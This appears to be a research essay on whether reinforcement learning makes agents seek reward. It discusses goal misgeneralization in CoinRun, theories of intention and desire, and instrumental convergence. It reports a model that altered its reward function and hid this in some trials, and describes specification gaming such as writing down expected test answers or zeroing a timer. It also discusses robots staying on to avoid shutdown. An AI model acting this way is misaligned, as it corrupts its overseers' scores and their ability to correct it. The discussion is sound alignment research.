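Christiano and Finnveden seem right about the direction of the pressure, but they may not be right about its strength. Suppose honest work earns an average reward of 0.90, and working out what the *grader* (the person, program or model that assigns the score) will accept earns 0.92. The update rule favours the second approach, but it can only strengthen reasoning that sometimes occurs, and an advantage of 0.02 may have little effect before training ends.

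### When many tasks are trained together

*Physics of RL* turns this into a small mathematical model. It sorts a system's attempts at a task into those where it reasons about the reward and acts on that reasoning, and those where it doesn't. This is *reward-seeking* in a wide sense, meaning that the system's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, whether it wants reward for its own sake or for something else. If p is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, the expected reward on a task is

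p × (average reward when reward-seeking) + (1 − p) × (average reward otherwise)

The rule for the two drawers shows how p changes if the two actions are "think about the grader" and "just do the task". The average change in the first preference is α × p × (1 − p) × the difference between the two average rewards. Suppose reward-seeking attempts earn 0.6 on average and the others 0.4. With a step size of 0.4, the average push is 0.02 per attempt at p = 0.5 and about 25 times smaller at p = 0.01. The preference for a rare way of thinking therefore grows slowly at first, even when that way of thinking works better. *Geodesic's Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this the "rich-get-richer" effect in a related toy model. Because of it, the solution a system learns can depend heavily on the strategies it starts with.

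Meanwhile the direct approach also improves, and at p = 0.01 it gets 99% of the practice. If it catches up, the two approaches earn the same reward and training no longer favors reward-seeking. So on a single task, reward-seeking wins in the model only if it starts out more skilled and the direct approach doesn't improve too fast, or if reward-seeking improves quickly enough to overtake the direct approach.

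Additional tasks can change this. Knowing how to solve a maze is of little use for writing a sonnet, but the habit of asking what the grader wants might carry over. Each new task then strengthens that habit, while the separate skills get little help from each other. In the simulations, which use up to 10,000 tasks, reward-seeking wins given enough tasks, provided it gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the direct skills. The less likely a system is to think about reward at the start, the more tasks this takes, and each tenfold drop in that probability multiplies the required number of tasks by about the same factor.

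Turner anticipated part of this in 2022. He wrote that training on a broad range of tasks might strengthen an agent's thoughts about reward, but that it also selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities.

The simulations assume, rather than show, that reward-seeking carries over better than its rivals, and the result depends on that assumption. One reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic is also useful for many tasks, and nobody would call arithmetic reward-seeking. Another reader wanted the model to include a penalty for the extra thinking. A system that has to solve the maze anyway may do better without first working out that the grader wants it solved. The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, such as the clean division into two kinds of attempt, and proposes measuring the relevant quantities in small language models. Until someone does,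 it gives a reason to expect more reward-seeking from broader training, but no estimate of how much.

### The coin at the end of the level

Turner and his critics agree that policies which earn the same reward in training can behave differently outside it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) deliberately produced such a case in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels that otherwise varied widely, so it couldn't simply memorise a route.

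The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in training, and the agent had learned something closer to the second. The reward function contained no mistake. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent scores badly in a new setting although it still acts capably and looks as if it is pursuing some other reward.

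Counting coins could easily hide this, because the agent often runs into a coin by accident. The experiment therefore included an invisible coin as a baseline. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) found that the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent didn't seek the coin out, and the small difference could come from its being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

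The agent might have been heading for the end wall rather than just going right, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time. They also tested the critic, the part of their actor-critic system that estimates future reward, on 950 images from different stages of the levels. Its estimate was highest near the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the wall was permeable, the policy moved the character past the spot where the critic predicted the most reward, so the agent was following neither the actual reward nor its own system's prediction of it.

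The result depends on how much the coin's position varied during training. With random positions in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more reliably. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the failure and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. More variation was needed in mazes, where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, then widened the area where the cheese could be. The agent kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large. In a third test, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Its rewards had never distinguished colour from shape, so the preference must have come from something else about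 the network or the training method.

CoinRun supports Turner's view that reward isn't automatically an agent's goal, but it is a weak test of his prediction. The agent saw only the game's pixels and couldn't read about reward or interfere with it, so it had little chance to develop a preference for the reward signal.

### Agents that have read about reward

Language models, by contrast, learn to predict enormous amounts of text before engineers train them with reward. That text includes discussions of graders, reward functions and AI systems that cheat. Turner has since said that he hadn't appreciated this in 2022. He had argued that a goal of getting reward would have to form early in training, before the system could have learned what reward was. He has withdrawn that argument, since a language model can think about reward from its first episode of reward training, and the update can strengthen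 that thought.

He now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did, for two further reasons. Models may have learned from their training data the stereotype that clever AIs chase reward, and may act it out. It also looks easy to deliberately make a language model put reward first, perhaps just by telling it to. He still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce such a system on its own.

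Turner distinguishes two kinds of behaviour that are both usually called "reward hacking". In *reward optimization*, the system tries to raise the signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting its reward function to return the largest possible number. In *specification gaming*, it scores well with a solution the designers didn't intend but leaves the scoring mechanism alone. For example, a model that is supposed to write a program might instead write down the answers the tests expect. Many people thought that language models' frequent cheating had already refuted Turner, but he thinks nearly all the observed cases are specification gaming.

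His main evidence is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that invited increasingly serious cheating, starting with flattery, and then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. Turner says the model altered its reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials. The paper reports 45 of 32,768, and in 7 of these the model also tried to hide what it had done. Even the higher rate is only about 0.14%, so the difference hardly affects his point that the model rarely tampered. But a comparison model that hadn't gone through the series never tampered in 100,000 trials, so training on milder cheating seems to have made tampering possible, if still rare.

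Turner has also said what would prove him wrong. Someone would have to publish a credible result in which a system

- chooses more reward without the task over the task without more reward in over 70% of clear choices, across a range of tasks,
- does so after standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or training on examples of it, and
- tries to influence the signal itself, for instance by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whoever assigns the reward.

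This is a demanding test. A model that spent every task working out what its grader would accept, but never touched the signal, would be a reward-seeker in the sense of *Physics of RL* and still wouldn't count against him. Such a model could behave quite badly when nobody was grading it, so some critics doubt that the distinction matters much. It does affect what engineers should protect, because guarding the computer that holds the score doesn't stop a model from writing the answers its grader expects.

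The boundary can also be hard to draw. Suppose a model has to make a program run faster and overwrites the timer so that it always shows zero. If the timer is part of the scoring mechanism, this is tampering. If the timer is something the mechanism takes readings from, like a camera, the model has only fed the mechanism a false reading.

We can't simply take the answer from a model's written reasoning either. Turner points out that a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may just mean that it wants to do well, or may be repeating how AIs talk in its training texts. It might also want the reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake.

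## When a goal is pursued for its own sake and when as a means

Suppose a critic says that the stamp robot's interest in stamps is merely instrumental. The critic might mean that the robot collects stamps in order to get reward. Or the critic might mean that the robot is an instrument of its builder, who sells the stamps and doesn't care for them. Or the critic might mean that the goal exists because it was useful, since the builder kept the training set-up whose robots brought in the most stamps.

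Only the remark about reward concerns the structure of the robot's motives, because it implies that the robot wants stamps as a means to something else. The remark about the builder concerns the builder's motives. A dealer who hires a passionate collector to hunt for rare stamps uses that passion to make money, but the collector still loves stamps. The remark about selection concerns the goal's history and leaves open what the robot wants now. Petersen (2020) makes a similar point about human reproduction in *Machines learning values*. Evolution got enough people to reproduce by making them find food, sex and caring for children rewarding, but it doesn't follow that reproduction is anyone's one true final goal.

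So a robot could want stamps for their own sake even if the builder it works for wants only money and its goal comes entirely from selection.

### Taking away the further thing

Soares's robot picks up dice because a trader swaps them for stamps. If it learns that the trader has left for good, it ignores the dice. By this test, a goal is instrumental if the agent drops it on learning that it no longer leads to what the agent wanted it for. Another test is to give the agent what it wanted whether or not it pursues the goal. If the trader promises the robot two stamps whether or not it brings dice, it has no reason to bring any. Giving the robot free dice, however, would not reduce its interest in stamps.

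An experimenter could test whether the robot collects stamps for the reward by convincing it that it will receive the maximum reward at every step from now on, whatever it does. A robot that collected stamps for the reward would then have no reason to continue. The reward has to be the maximum, because a robot that expected only ten extra points could still add to them by collecting stamps.

A robot that keeps gathering dice after the trader has left may have found another trader, so its persistence shows only that it isn't gathering them to get that trader's stamps. An agent can also want something both as an end and as a means. For example, a professional cook who loves cooking might cook less after winning the lottery, but not stop.

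*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) turns a closely related test into a formal definition of intention. In its simplest example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. In a diagram of this case, one arrow runs from Bob's decision to the insurance payment and another from the payment to Bob's utility. A third arrow runs from the decision to Alice's car, but no arrow runs from the car to Bob's utility.

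To test whether Bob intended a result of burning the garage, suppose that result were certain to happen even if he left the garage alone. He intended it if leaving the garage alone would then be as good for him as burning it. Say the payment is worth 10 to Bob and nothing else matters to him, so burning the garage is worth 10 and leaving it alone is worth 0. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, leaving it alone would also be worth 10, so Bob intended to get the payment. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0, so the car's destruction was a side effect, even though Bob foresaw it.

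An agent may also act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, but would keep the money if giving brought only one of these. The full definition therefore fixes a set of outcomes together and requires the set to be as small as possible. Without this requirement, the set could also include the charity's newsletter, which would then count as intended even though Alice never wanted it.

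Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its own model of the world contains a path of causal arrows from its decision through the outcome to its utility. Such a path isn't enough for intention, which also depends on the probabilities and utilities in that model. In an old philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's model, the pedestrian and his uncle are different people, so he didn't intend this death.

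This definition separates intended outcomes from side effects, but it doesn't separate ends from means. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, run the machine and keep anyone from switching it off, as well as to deliver the coffee. To identify the means, we have to assume the coffee will be delivered whatever the robot does, and check which of the other steps it would then drop.

Observers who don't know the agent's utility function can use another version of the definition, in which they fix an outcome and check whether the agent changes its behaviour. This gives the same answers as the original definition if the agent always responds to changes as well as possible and never changes its policy without gaining by it. Ward and colleagues apply this version to the CoinRun agent, which kept running to the end of the level even with the coin directly in front of it, so getting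 the coin was not a sufficient reason for its policy. An agent trained with coins in varied places does pass the test. Real systems meet the conditions only roughly. When the researchers tried the method on a language model, a sentence meant to fix an outcome may instead have changed what the model took the request to be about.

### Rats and spoiled food

An experimenter can test whether a rat presses a lever as a means of getting food by making it dislike the food. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them another kind that didn't depend on pressing. They then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and the other an aversion to the free food, by letting the rats eat the food and making them ill with an injection of lithium chloride. Finally, they gave the rats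 the lever again, but now pressing produced no food. The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than those with an aversion to the free food.

No food came during the test, so the rats couldn't learn then that pressing now had an unpleasant result. They had to combine what they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad. The other group had also been ill, so the illness alone can't explain the difference, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were similarly strong. Pressing was therefore a means for these rats. The experiment wasn't designed to show whether they wanted the food itself, its taste or relief from hunger.

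The results are less clear when an animal must take two actions to get the reward. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse, for a drink. After a single session with sugar solution as the drink, eight rats got the lithium injection immediately and eight got it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. In a test without sugar the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the final action less often than the other rats, but performed the earlier action just as often.

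In a second experiment, all the rats were injected at once, and half of them then tasted the sugar again before the test. That half did cut back on the earlier action. It seems they had to learn by drinking the sugar that they now disliked it before the dislike could affect a step so far from the drink. So a rat that keeps pulling the chain isn't necessarily pulling it for its own sake.

Some rats keep pressing a lever for food even after they have had plenty of opportunity to learn that they no longer like it. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned to press different levers in response to different signals, earning sugar pellets. Some were then given lithium chloride, which put them off the pellets, and over several days they ate far fewer. In a test without pellets, they still pressed as much as rats that had received a saline injection. They pressed less once pressing produced pellets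 again. Pressing had become a habit, which is hard to call either a means or an end. The rats pressed because pressing had led to food they liked, and their new dislike of the food didn't affect their pressing until they received it again.

### The shop door

A small calculation shows how such a habit can arise in a machine. Liljeholm (2021), in *Agency and goal-directed choice*, gives the standard formula for the value of an action to an agent with a world model:

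Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × [r(s′) + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

T is the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′, r is the reward in s′, and the last term is the value of the best action available in s′, discounted by γ for the delay. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a robot in the street can walk to the door of a shop, where it can take a stamp worth 1. Like the squares in Murphy's corridor, reaching the door yields no reward itself but acquires a learned value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

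If this robot learns that the shop has no more stamps, the door immediately becomes worthless to it. A robot without a world model stores only two numbers, 0.9 for walking to the door and 1 for taking the stamp, and it can change them only through experience. Suppose that after each action it moves that action's number halfway towards the sum of the reward it just got and 0.9 times the number stored for the next action.

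| | Walking to the door | Taking the stamp |
|---|---|---|
| Before the stamps ran out | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| After one wasted trip | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| After two | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| After three | 0.45 | 0.13 |

The value the robot assigns to the door doesn't drop on the first wasted trip, because the robot updates it before finding the shelf empty. If staying at home has a value of 0.5 and the robot always takes the option with the higher value, it makes three wasted trips before it stops going.

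During these trips the robot fails the test for wanting the door as a means, since it doesn't drop the door when the stamps are gone. But the door isn't quite an end either. Its value came from stamps and drains away without them, whereas a robot that wanted to visit the door for its own sake would keep going. The difference disappears if the engineers switch off learning before the first wasted trip. The robot will then walk to the door for as long as it runs, and nothing it wants explains why. One could call this an intrinsic goal in a thin sense or a habit that nobody can break, and the choice doesn't affect any prediction. (Whether people's lasting desires begin as learned values of this kind is a question for the psychology of development.)

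### When a person's means becomes the machine's end

A designer can also write the value of a means, such as the door, directly into the reward function. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables better, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she eats them only for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. In the second case, an assistant rewarded for serving vegetables would treat Alice's means to health as an end in itself.

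The paper illustrates how much damage this can do with a three-state example, which can be pictured as a robot that buys rare stamps. The robot receives a reward of 0 for each day at home and −1 for each day queuing outside an auction. Getting the stamp brings a large reward M, after which the robot is back at home. Each day it tries to leave home for an auction, it succeeds with only a small probability ε. Once in the queue, it can get the stamp or stay where it is.

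Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. A robot that always moves on spends an average of 100 days at home, one in the queue and one getting the stamp. It earns 99 in 102 days, or about 0.97 a day. Suppose the reward function wrongly gives 5 for a day in the queue. By this faulty measure, moving on earns about 1.03 a day, while staying in the queue earns 5. A robot that maximises the faulty reward therefore queues for ever and loses 1 a day by the true measure, the worst possible result.

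The queue is a tempting thing to reward because it is only a step away from 100, so its value is almost as high as the stamp's. Marklund and colleagues define conflation as a mixture of the two quantities. Apart from shifting and scaling, the faulty reward is

(1 − β) × true reward + β × value

With the numbers above, a β of about 2% is enough to keep the robot in the queue. The general theorem is that for any fixed minimum β, however small, maximising the faulty reward gives the worst possible result if M is large enough and ε small enough.

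Engineers can make this mistake by accident. They often learn a reward function from people's choices between short pieces of behaviour, and a standard method assumes that people compare only the rewards within each piece. But people also consider where each piece leads. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do so in a particular way, and the data are unlimited and link all the states, the method learns a reward function that ranks states exactly by their value. The auction robot would then queue for ever even if M were 1.02.

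The theorems about the worst result cover only the three-state example. The paper suggests that the danger is greatest where the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some valuable but unrewarding state is easy to stay in, but it leaves a general proof to future work. The precise mixture is also probably too neat for real reward functions. The result follows only if a policy maximises the faulty reward, which training doesn't guarantee.

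In a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent learned to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge from a learned reward function. The agent had to use a ladder on the way to a key, but it went to the top rung and stayed there because the learned function gave high reward for being on the way to the key.

### Can an agent learn a new final goal?

In the cases so far, things became ends through a leftover habit or someone's mistake. It is harder to see how an agent could learn a new final goal the way it learns which shop has stamps. Petersen's reason is that a system that learns corrects itself against some standard, unlike one that is merely changed, as by a blow to the head. But if the system corrects a goal against a standard, the goal is a means to meeting that standard, and the standard was the final goal all along. The chess program AlphaZero learned to value its queen, yet it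 gives the queen up whenever the sacrifice wins the game. Petersen reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom sees reinforcement learning in general this way. On Bostrom's view, the agent gets better at estimating what is useful, while its final value remains its fixed reward function.

This argument assumes that the standard belongs to the agent, which is true of a planner that consults a reward function when it chooses. But a robot trained by policy gradient may have no representation of its reward function, so training can give it a goal that serves no further goal of its own. The goal served the reward function only in the sense that the builder's training set-up favoured robots that bring in stamps. So the puzzle applies to agents that revise their goals by their own standards, not to every agent that training changes.

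Petersen explains why some agents revise their own goals by arguing that a vague final goal leaves them something to learn. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to realise whatever values someone has described in a sealed envelope. The machine can learn a great deal about what its goal requires without changing the goal. Petersen's human example is Ebenezer Scrooge, Dickens's miser, who goes from hoarding money to spreading good cheer. Scrooge can be described as learning a new final goal, or as always wanting happiness and learning what it consists of. Petersen accepts either as learning a final value.

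But which explanation is right matters for predicting what Scrooge will do. Suppose that by February, generosity is making him miserable and he is sure it always will. If he was generous for the sake of happiness, he will stop, but if generosity has become an end in itself, he will continue despite the misery.

An agent filling in a vague goal also needs a way to choose between candidates. Petersen suggests that it adjusts its beliefs and goals to fit one another as well as possible, much as someone planning a wedding tries out seating arrangements. He accepts that one could then call this overall fit the agent's true goal, one that is fixed and cannot be learned. The regress stops there, but overall fit has far less content as a goal than stamps or happiness, and it can produce definite goals only from wants the agent already has.

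### Means that serve almost any end

Some means are useful for so many ends that one might predict an agent will pursue them without knowing its final goal. For example, a switched-off robot can't collect stamps, fetch coffee or win at chess, so a robot with any of these goals has a reason to stay on. The thesis of *instrumental convergence* is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same few means, such as staying in operation, gaining resources and keeping their goals unchanged. Many researchers group these means under the term "power".

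Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines how far one can prove that agents with different goals would seek power and survival as means. He measures an agent's position by the range of lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. He draws the agent's utility function at random, without favouring any outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If that position extends the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. An agent that no longer exists has just one lottery, over whatever happens without it. An agent that survives can usually get the same lottery by doing nothing, and has others to choose from, so a random agent is normally more likely to choose survival.

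Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with random goals will prefer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them and leave the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 25% and leave the rest at about 8% each. An agent that dreads one outcome and likes all the others equally prefers the first position, while an agent that cares only about getting one outcome prefers the second. Which position gives more useful power therefore depends on the goal. Tarsney concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may not predict much, except for agents with a good chance of getting nearly absolute power. His agents all maximise expected utility, and he doesn't argue that real systems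 will have anything like random goals.

Arguments for existential risk from power-seeking AI require a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that neither the leading informal defence nor the theorems establish it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) identifies a related gap, which is that something can serve one of an agent's final goals without serving all of them together. For example, a robot that wants stamps and wants to do as its builder asks has a reason to stay on, but it also has a reason to shut down when the builder reaches for the switch. One can't predict what it will do without knowing how much weight each goal has.

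The counterfactual test also applies when staying on is only a means. Soares's robot would let someone switch it off if it were convinced that a better robot would then put more stamps in the same inventory. Marklund and colleagues describe a machine that they think would treat self-preservation as an end in itself. Its user ultimately wants it to shut down, but a faulty reward function also gives it reward for each step towards shutting down, so it stays on to repeat those steps. Yet this machine also seems to want to stay on only as a means. It takes the steps towards shutdown as an end in themselves, and it has to be running to take them.

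## Whether an artificial agent has desires at all

Asking whether a robot wants stamps as an end or as a means assumes that it wants something. Philosophers disagree about what wanting is, and some of their theories imply that no robot described so far wants anything. Three machines make useful test cases. The *planner* is Soares's robot, whose programmer wrote its utility function by hand. The *trained robot* learned to fill albums through policy-gradient updates, and the engineers switched off its learning before delivering it. The *language-model agent* is a program that repeatedly sends a language model a stored goal and notes on what has happened so far, then carries out the actions in the model's replies. Suppose its user has given it a budget and told it to buy rare stamps online.

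### Theories of desire

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Nora wants tea, so she will probably make some, enjoy the thought of drinking it and think it's a good idea. Theories of desire differ mainly over which of these effects is essential.

The most widely held theory defines desire by its connection to action. In its simplest version, to want tea is to be disposed to do things that bring tea about. This would mean that a woman who stutters wants to stutter, so philosophers such as Michael Smith add beliefs to the theory. In their version, to want tea is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. This may still count too many things as desires. A nervous tennis player who believes that a certain serve will cause a double fault may become disposed to serve that way without wanting the fault. Some philosophers therefore say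 that a desire has the *function* of producing action, which the belief about the serve lacks. The theory may also be too strict, since people seem to want things that no action could bring about, such as never having been born.

The planner fits this theory well, because its predictions function as beliefs. The trained robot clearly fits only the simplest version, since its policy may move the arm towards the stamp without predicting anything. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) similarly defines desires as representations of a target state or rankings of such states, and finds good reasons to ascribe them to many AI systems.

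On pleasure-based theories, to want tea is to be disposed to feel pleased when one seems to be getting it and displeased when one doesn't. Galen Strawson, who defends this view, imagines creatures that can feel but can't act, and thinks they would still want whatever would please them. The planner acts but, as far as anyone can tell, feels nothing, so on this view it has no desires. The language-model agent may write that it is thrilled with a stamp, but it learned from texts in which people write such things, so this is weak evidence that it feels anything. Critics think that getting what one wants *causes* pleasure, in which case wanting must be something other than a disposition to feel pleasure.

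Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie compare desire to perception. On their view, to want tea is for tea to appear good to you. This differs from believing that tea is good, just as you can believe that going to the dentist is good without it seeming good to you. It isn't clear what an appearance of goodness would be in the planner. The planner ranks outcomes by utility, but a program that sorts invoices also ranks them by number, presumably without any of them appearing good to it. Still, the planner may not need such appearances to have desires, since rats seem to want to get away from cats and probably don't represent anything as good.

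On Timothy Schroeder's theory, the least intuitive of the group, to desire something intrinsically is to represent it in a way that makes it count as a reward and drive learning. He bases this on the brain's dopamine system, which he takes to be the common cause of desire's familiar effects. Action and pleasure are only the usual results of a desire, so a creature that could neither move nor feel could still want sunny days. Many philosophers find that hard to accept, but the theory explains why a parent's desire for a child's welfare can stay equally strong when tiredness makes the parent less likely to act on it.

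Schroeder's theory has surprising implications for robots. The planner has no desires, because it learns only to predict and nothing it represents counts as a reward in its learning. The trained robot's learning was driven by a detector in the training equipment that registered stamps in the album. If the equipment counts as part of the robot, the robot wanted stamps in the album during training and stopped wanting them when the engineers switched the learning off, although it still fills albums.

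Daniel Dennett held that a system has whichever desires we would attribute to it to best predict its overall behaviour, however it works inside. We can predict a chess program's next move more easily by supposing that it wants to capture the queen than by tracing its code. Supposing that a pocket calculator wants correct sums doesn't help us predict anything new.

| What a desire is | Planner | Trained robot | Language-model agent |
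|---|---|---|---|
| A disposition to act on one's beliefs | Wants stamps | Wants nothing, unless training gave it beliefs | Wants stamps, if it has beliefs about how to get them |
| A disposition to feel pleasure | Wants nothing, unless it can feel | The same | The same |
| An appearance of something as good | Doubtful | Doubtful | Unclear |
| A representation that counts as reward in learning | Wants nothing | Wants nothing once learning stops | Wants nothing, unless learning within a session counts |
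| Whatever best predicts the system | Wants stamps | Wants full albums, as far as this predicts it | Wants stamps, if it keeps pursuing them |

### The robot that shoots at blue

The predictive view can go wrong, although it looks easiest to apply because an observer needs only behaviour. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gives an example in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*. His robot moves forward, scans the area with a camera and fires a laser at any part of the picture where the blue value passes a threshold. Anyone watching would say that it wants to rid the world of blue objects.

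Then somebody puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a blue hologram. The robot ignores the projector and shoots at the hologram, without effect, every time it enters the room. If somebody fits a lens that inverts the colours, the robot doesn't resist or correct for the change, and shoots at yellow things instead. Adding a side module with human intelligence would make no difference, because the program would keep firing at blue pixels even if the module understood holograms. Alexander concludes that the robot executes behaviours and has no goal to maximise or minimise. If the Department of Homeland Security built it to attack terrorists in blue uniforms, the goal was the department's. He also rejects giving the robot a more complicated goal with an exception for holograms, which he compares to overfitting a curve.

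Someone who holds Dennett's view can accept nearly all of this. The supposed goal stops predicting the robot's behaviour once the hologram appears, whereas a description of the program predicts it in every room. So the robot doesn't have that goal by the predictive standard either, or has it only in a weak sense. The case counts against inferring a goal from a narrow range of situations. "Get the coin" likewise stopped predicting the CoinRun agent's behaviour, but another goal, "go right", still predicted it.

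In a comment on Alexander's post, Wei Dai makes the case harder by imagining a robot with the same behaviour but a different program. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, always predicts that a blue cell will change colour when shot, and gives blue cells negative utility. This robot shoots at the hologram because it expects the shot to work. If desire is defined by action and belief, there is a reason to treat it differently from Alexander's robot, since it chooses by predicted results. An observer who judges only by behaviour can't tell the two apart. Wei Dai asked what his robot actually wants, given that the real world isn't a grid of cells with intrinsic colours, and one reply was that this question needn't bother the robot. The same difficulty arises for the stamp planner whose new model has no variable for stamps.

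Language-model agents test the predictive view. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), note that coding agents break a task into parts, write code across many files, run tests and try again when a plan fails. A natural way to predict this behaviour is to suppose that the agents want to satisfy the user. But their goals come from a prompt, each session starts without memories, and a slight rewording can change what the model does. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the claim that language models have desires. They leave the question open, but consider possible replies. Each session may produce a separate agent with its own desires, or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind the varied behaviour.

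The second reply needs care because, like stampyness, "it wants to please the user" could be stretched to fit almost anything the model does. The first reply makes a more definite prediction, that the stamp-buying agent will find another dealer within the same session if one fails to deliver.

### What an internal state is for

Other philosophers think that a system's past helps determine what it wants. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, because ancestors whose hearts pumped well left more descendants. A thing's *selected function* is the effect for which evolution or learning kept it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out, this notion allows for malfunction, because a pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it.

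A thing can persist because of an effect that isn't its function. If a man grips a live pole and the current stops him from letting go, his grip persists because it lets electricity run through him, but that isn't what the grip is for. Many accounts of function therefore require a process of selection. Training seems to qualify, since it keeps the parameters that produce better results. Goldstein and Levinstein note that mutations are random while training adjusts parameters in a useful direction, but they don't think this difference affects what the parameters are for.

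Fred Dretske used learning to explain how thoughts can cause behaviour because of what they are about. The problem is that an internal state seems to move the body through its electrical and chemical properties alone, whatever it represents. Dretske's answer is easiest to follow with a bird that learns to eat red pellets:

1. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view.
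2. The bird happens to peck at some, and they taste good.
3. Learning connects that visual state to pecking.
4. The connection forms partly because the state goes with red pellets. If the state had been just as common without them, pecking in that state wouldn't have paid.

Once a bird has learned to peck at red pellets, an internal state triggers the peck, partly because that state indicates red pellets. Dretske says that the state now represents red pellets and that thought governs the pecking. A thermostat also has an internal state that occurs at low temperatures and switches on the heating, but an engineer made that connection. Dennett objected that it wasn't clear why learning should matter when evolution or design could set up the same connection. One answer is that an agent needs some independence from what its designer knew, though that doesn't fully explain why inherited connections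 can't count.

### Goals from reinforcement learning

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, accepts the learning requirement but thinks that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. His example is AlexNet, a neural network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. It was trained by *supervised learning*, in which a program shows the network a picture, compares its answer with the correct label and adjusts its parameters. A pattern of activity inside AlexNet comes to correlate with pictures of pandas, and training connects this pattern to the label "panda" because of this correlation. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, but it seems to pursue no goal.

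Butlin finds two relevant differences between AlexNet and a system that learns by reward. AlexNet's feedback contains the right answer for the picture it has just seen, while a reward is only a number, and the best action may earn no immediate reward. AlexNet's answer also has no effect on which picture comes next, whereas a reinforcement learner's actions affect the situations it meets later. It therefore has to learn how to reach situations where reward is available, as the robot that learned to walk to the shop door did.

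Butlin defines an agent as a system that produces some of its outputs selectively as a result of a process that includes learning. That process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and must serve to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode. The agent needn't represent where its actions lead. In one of Butlin's examples, a system follows a fixed policy many times, averages the total reward that came after each action, and then favours the actions with higher averages. REINFORCE, which also credits actions with the reward of a whole episode, would presumably qualify too.

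Butlin's argument has some unexpected results. The robot with two drawers isn't an agent, because opening a drawer doesn't change the situation it faces next. Planners whose programmers supply the model aren't agents either, because they don't learn. This would exclude Hay's device, even though it could fill the world with stamps. It wouldn't exclude Soares's robot, which learns its model from its sensors. A language model trained only to predict the next word isn't an agent, because its guesses during training don't affect the text it sees next. The argument doesn't exclude chatbots that engineers have trained further with rewards.

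For Butlin, the trained robot remains an agent after the engineers switch off its learning, because agency depends on how its dispositions arose and not on whether it can still learn. Schroeder's view differs on this point.

Butlin also distinguishes functions from goals. AlexNet's panda pattern has a function, as a heart does, but a goal belongs to a whole system, and in reinforcement learning that goal is greater reward over an episode. He says this definition isn't meant to capture what a person has in mind when acting, or what separates an animal's goal-directed behaviour from its habits. The senses of "goal" can diverge, as they do when the CoinRun agent runs past the coin to the end of the level. It falls short of its goal in Butlin's sense but achieves the goal that best predicts its behaviour.

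### Acting for reasons

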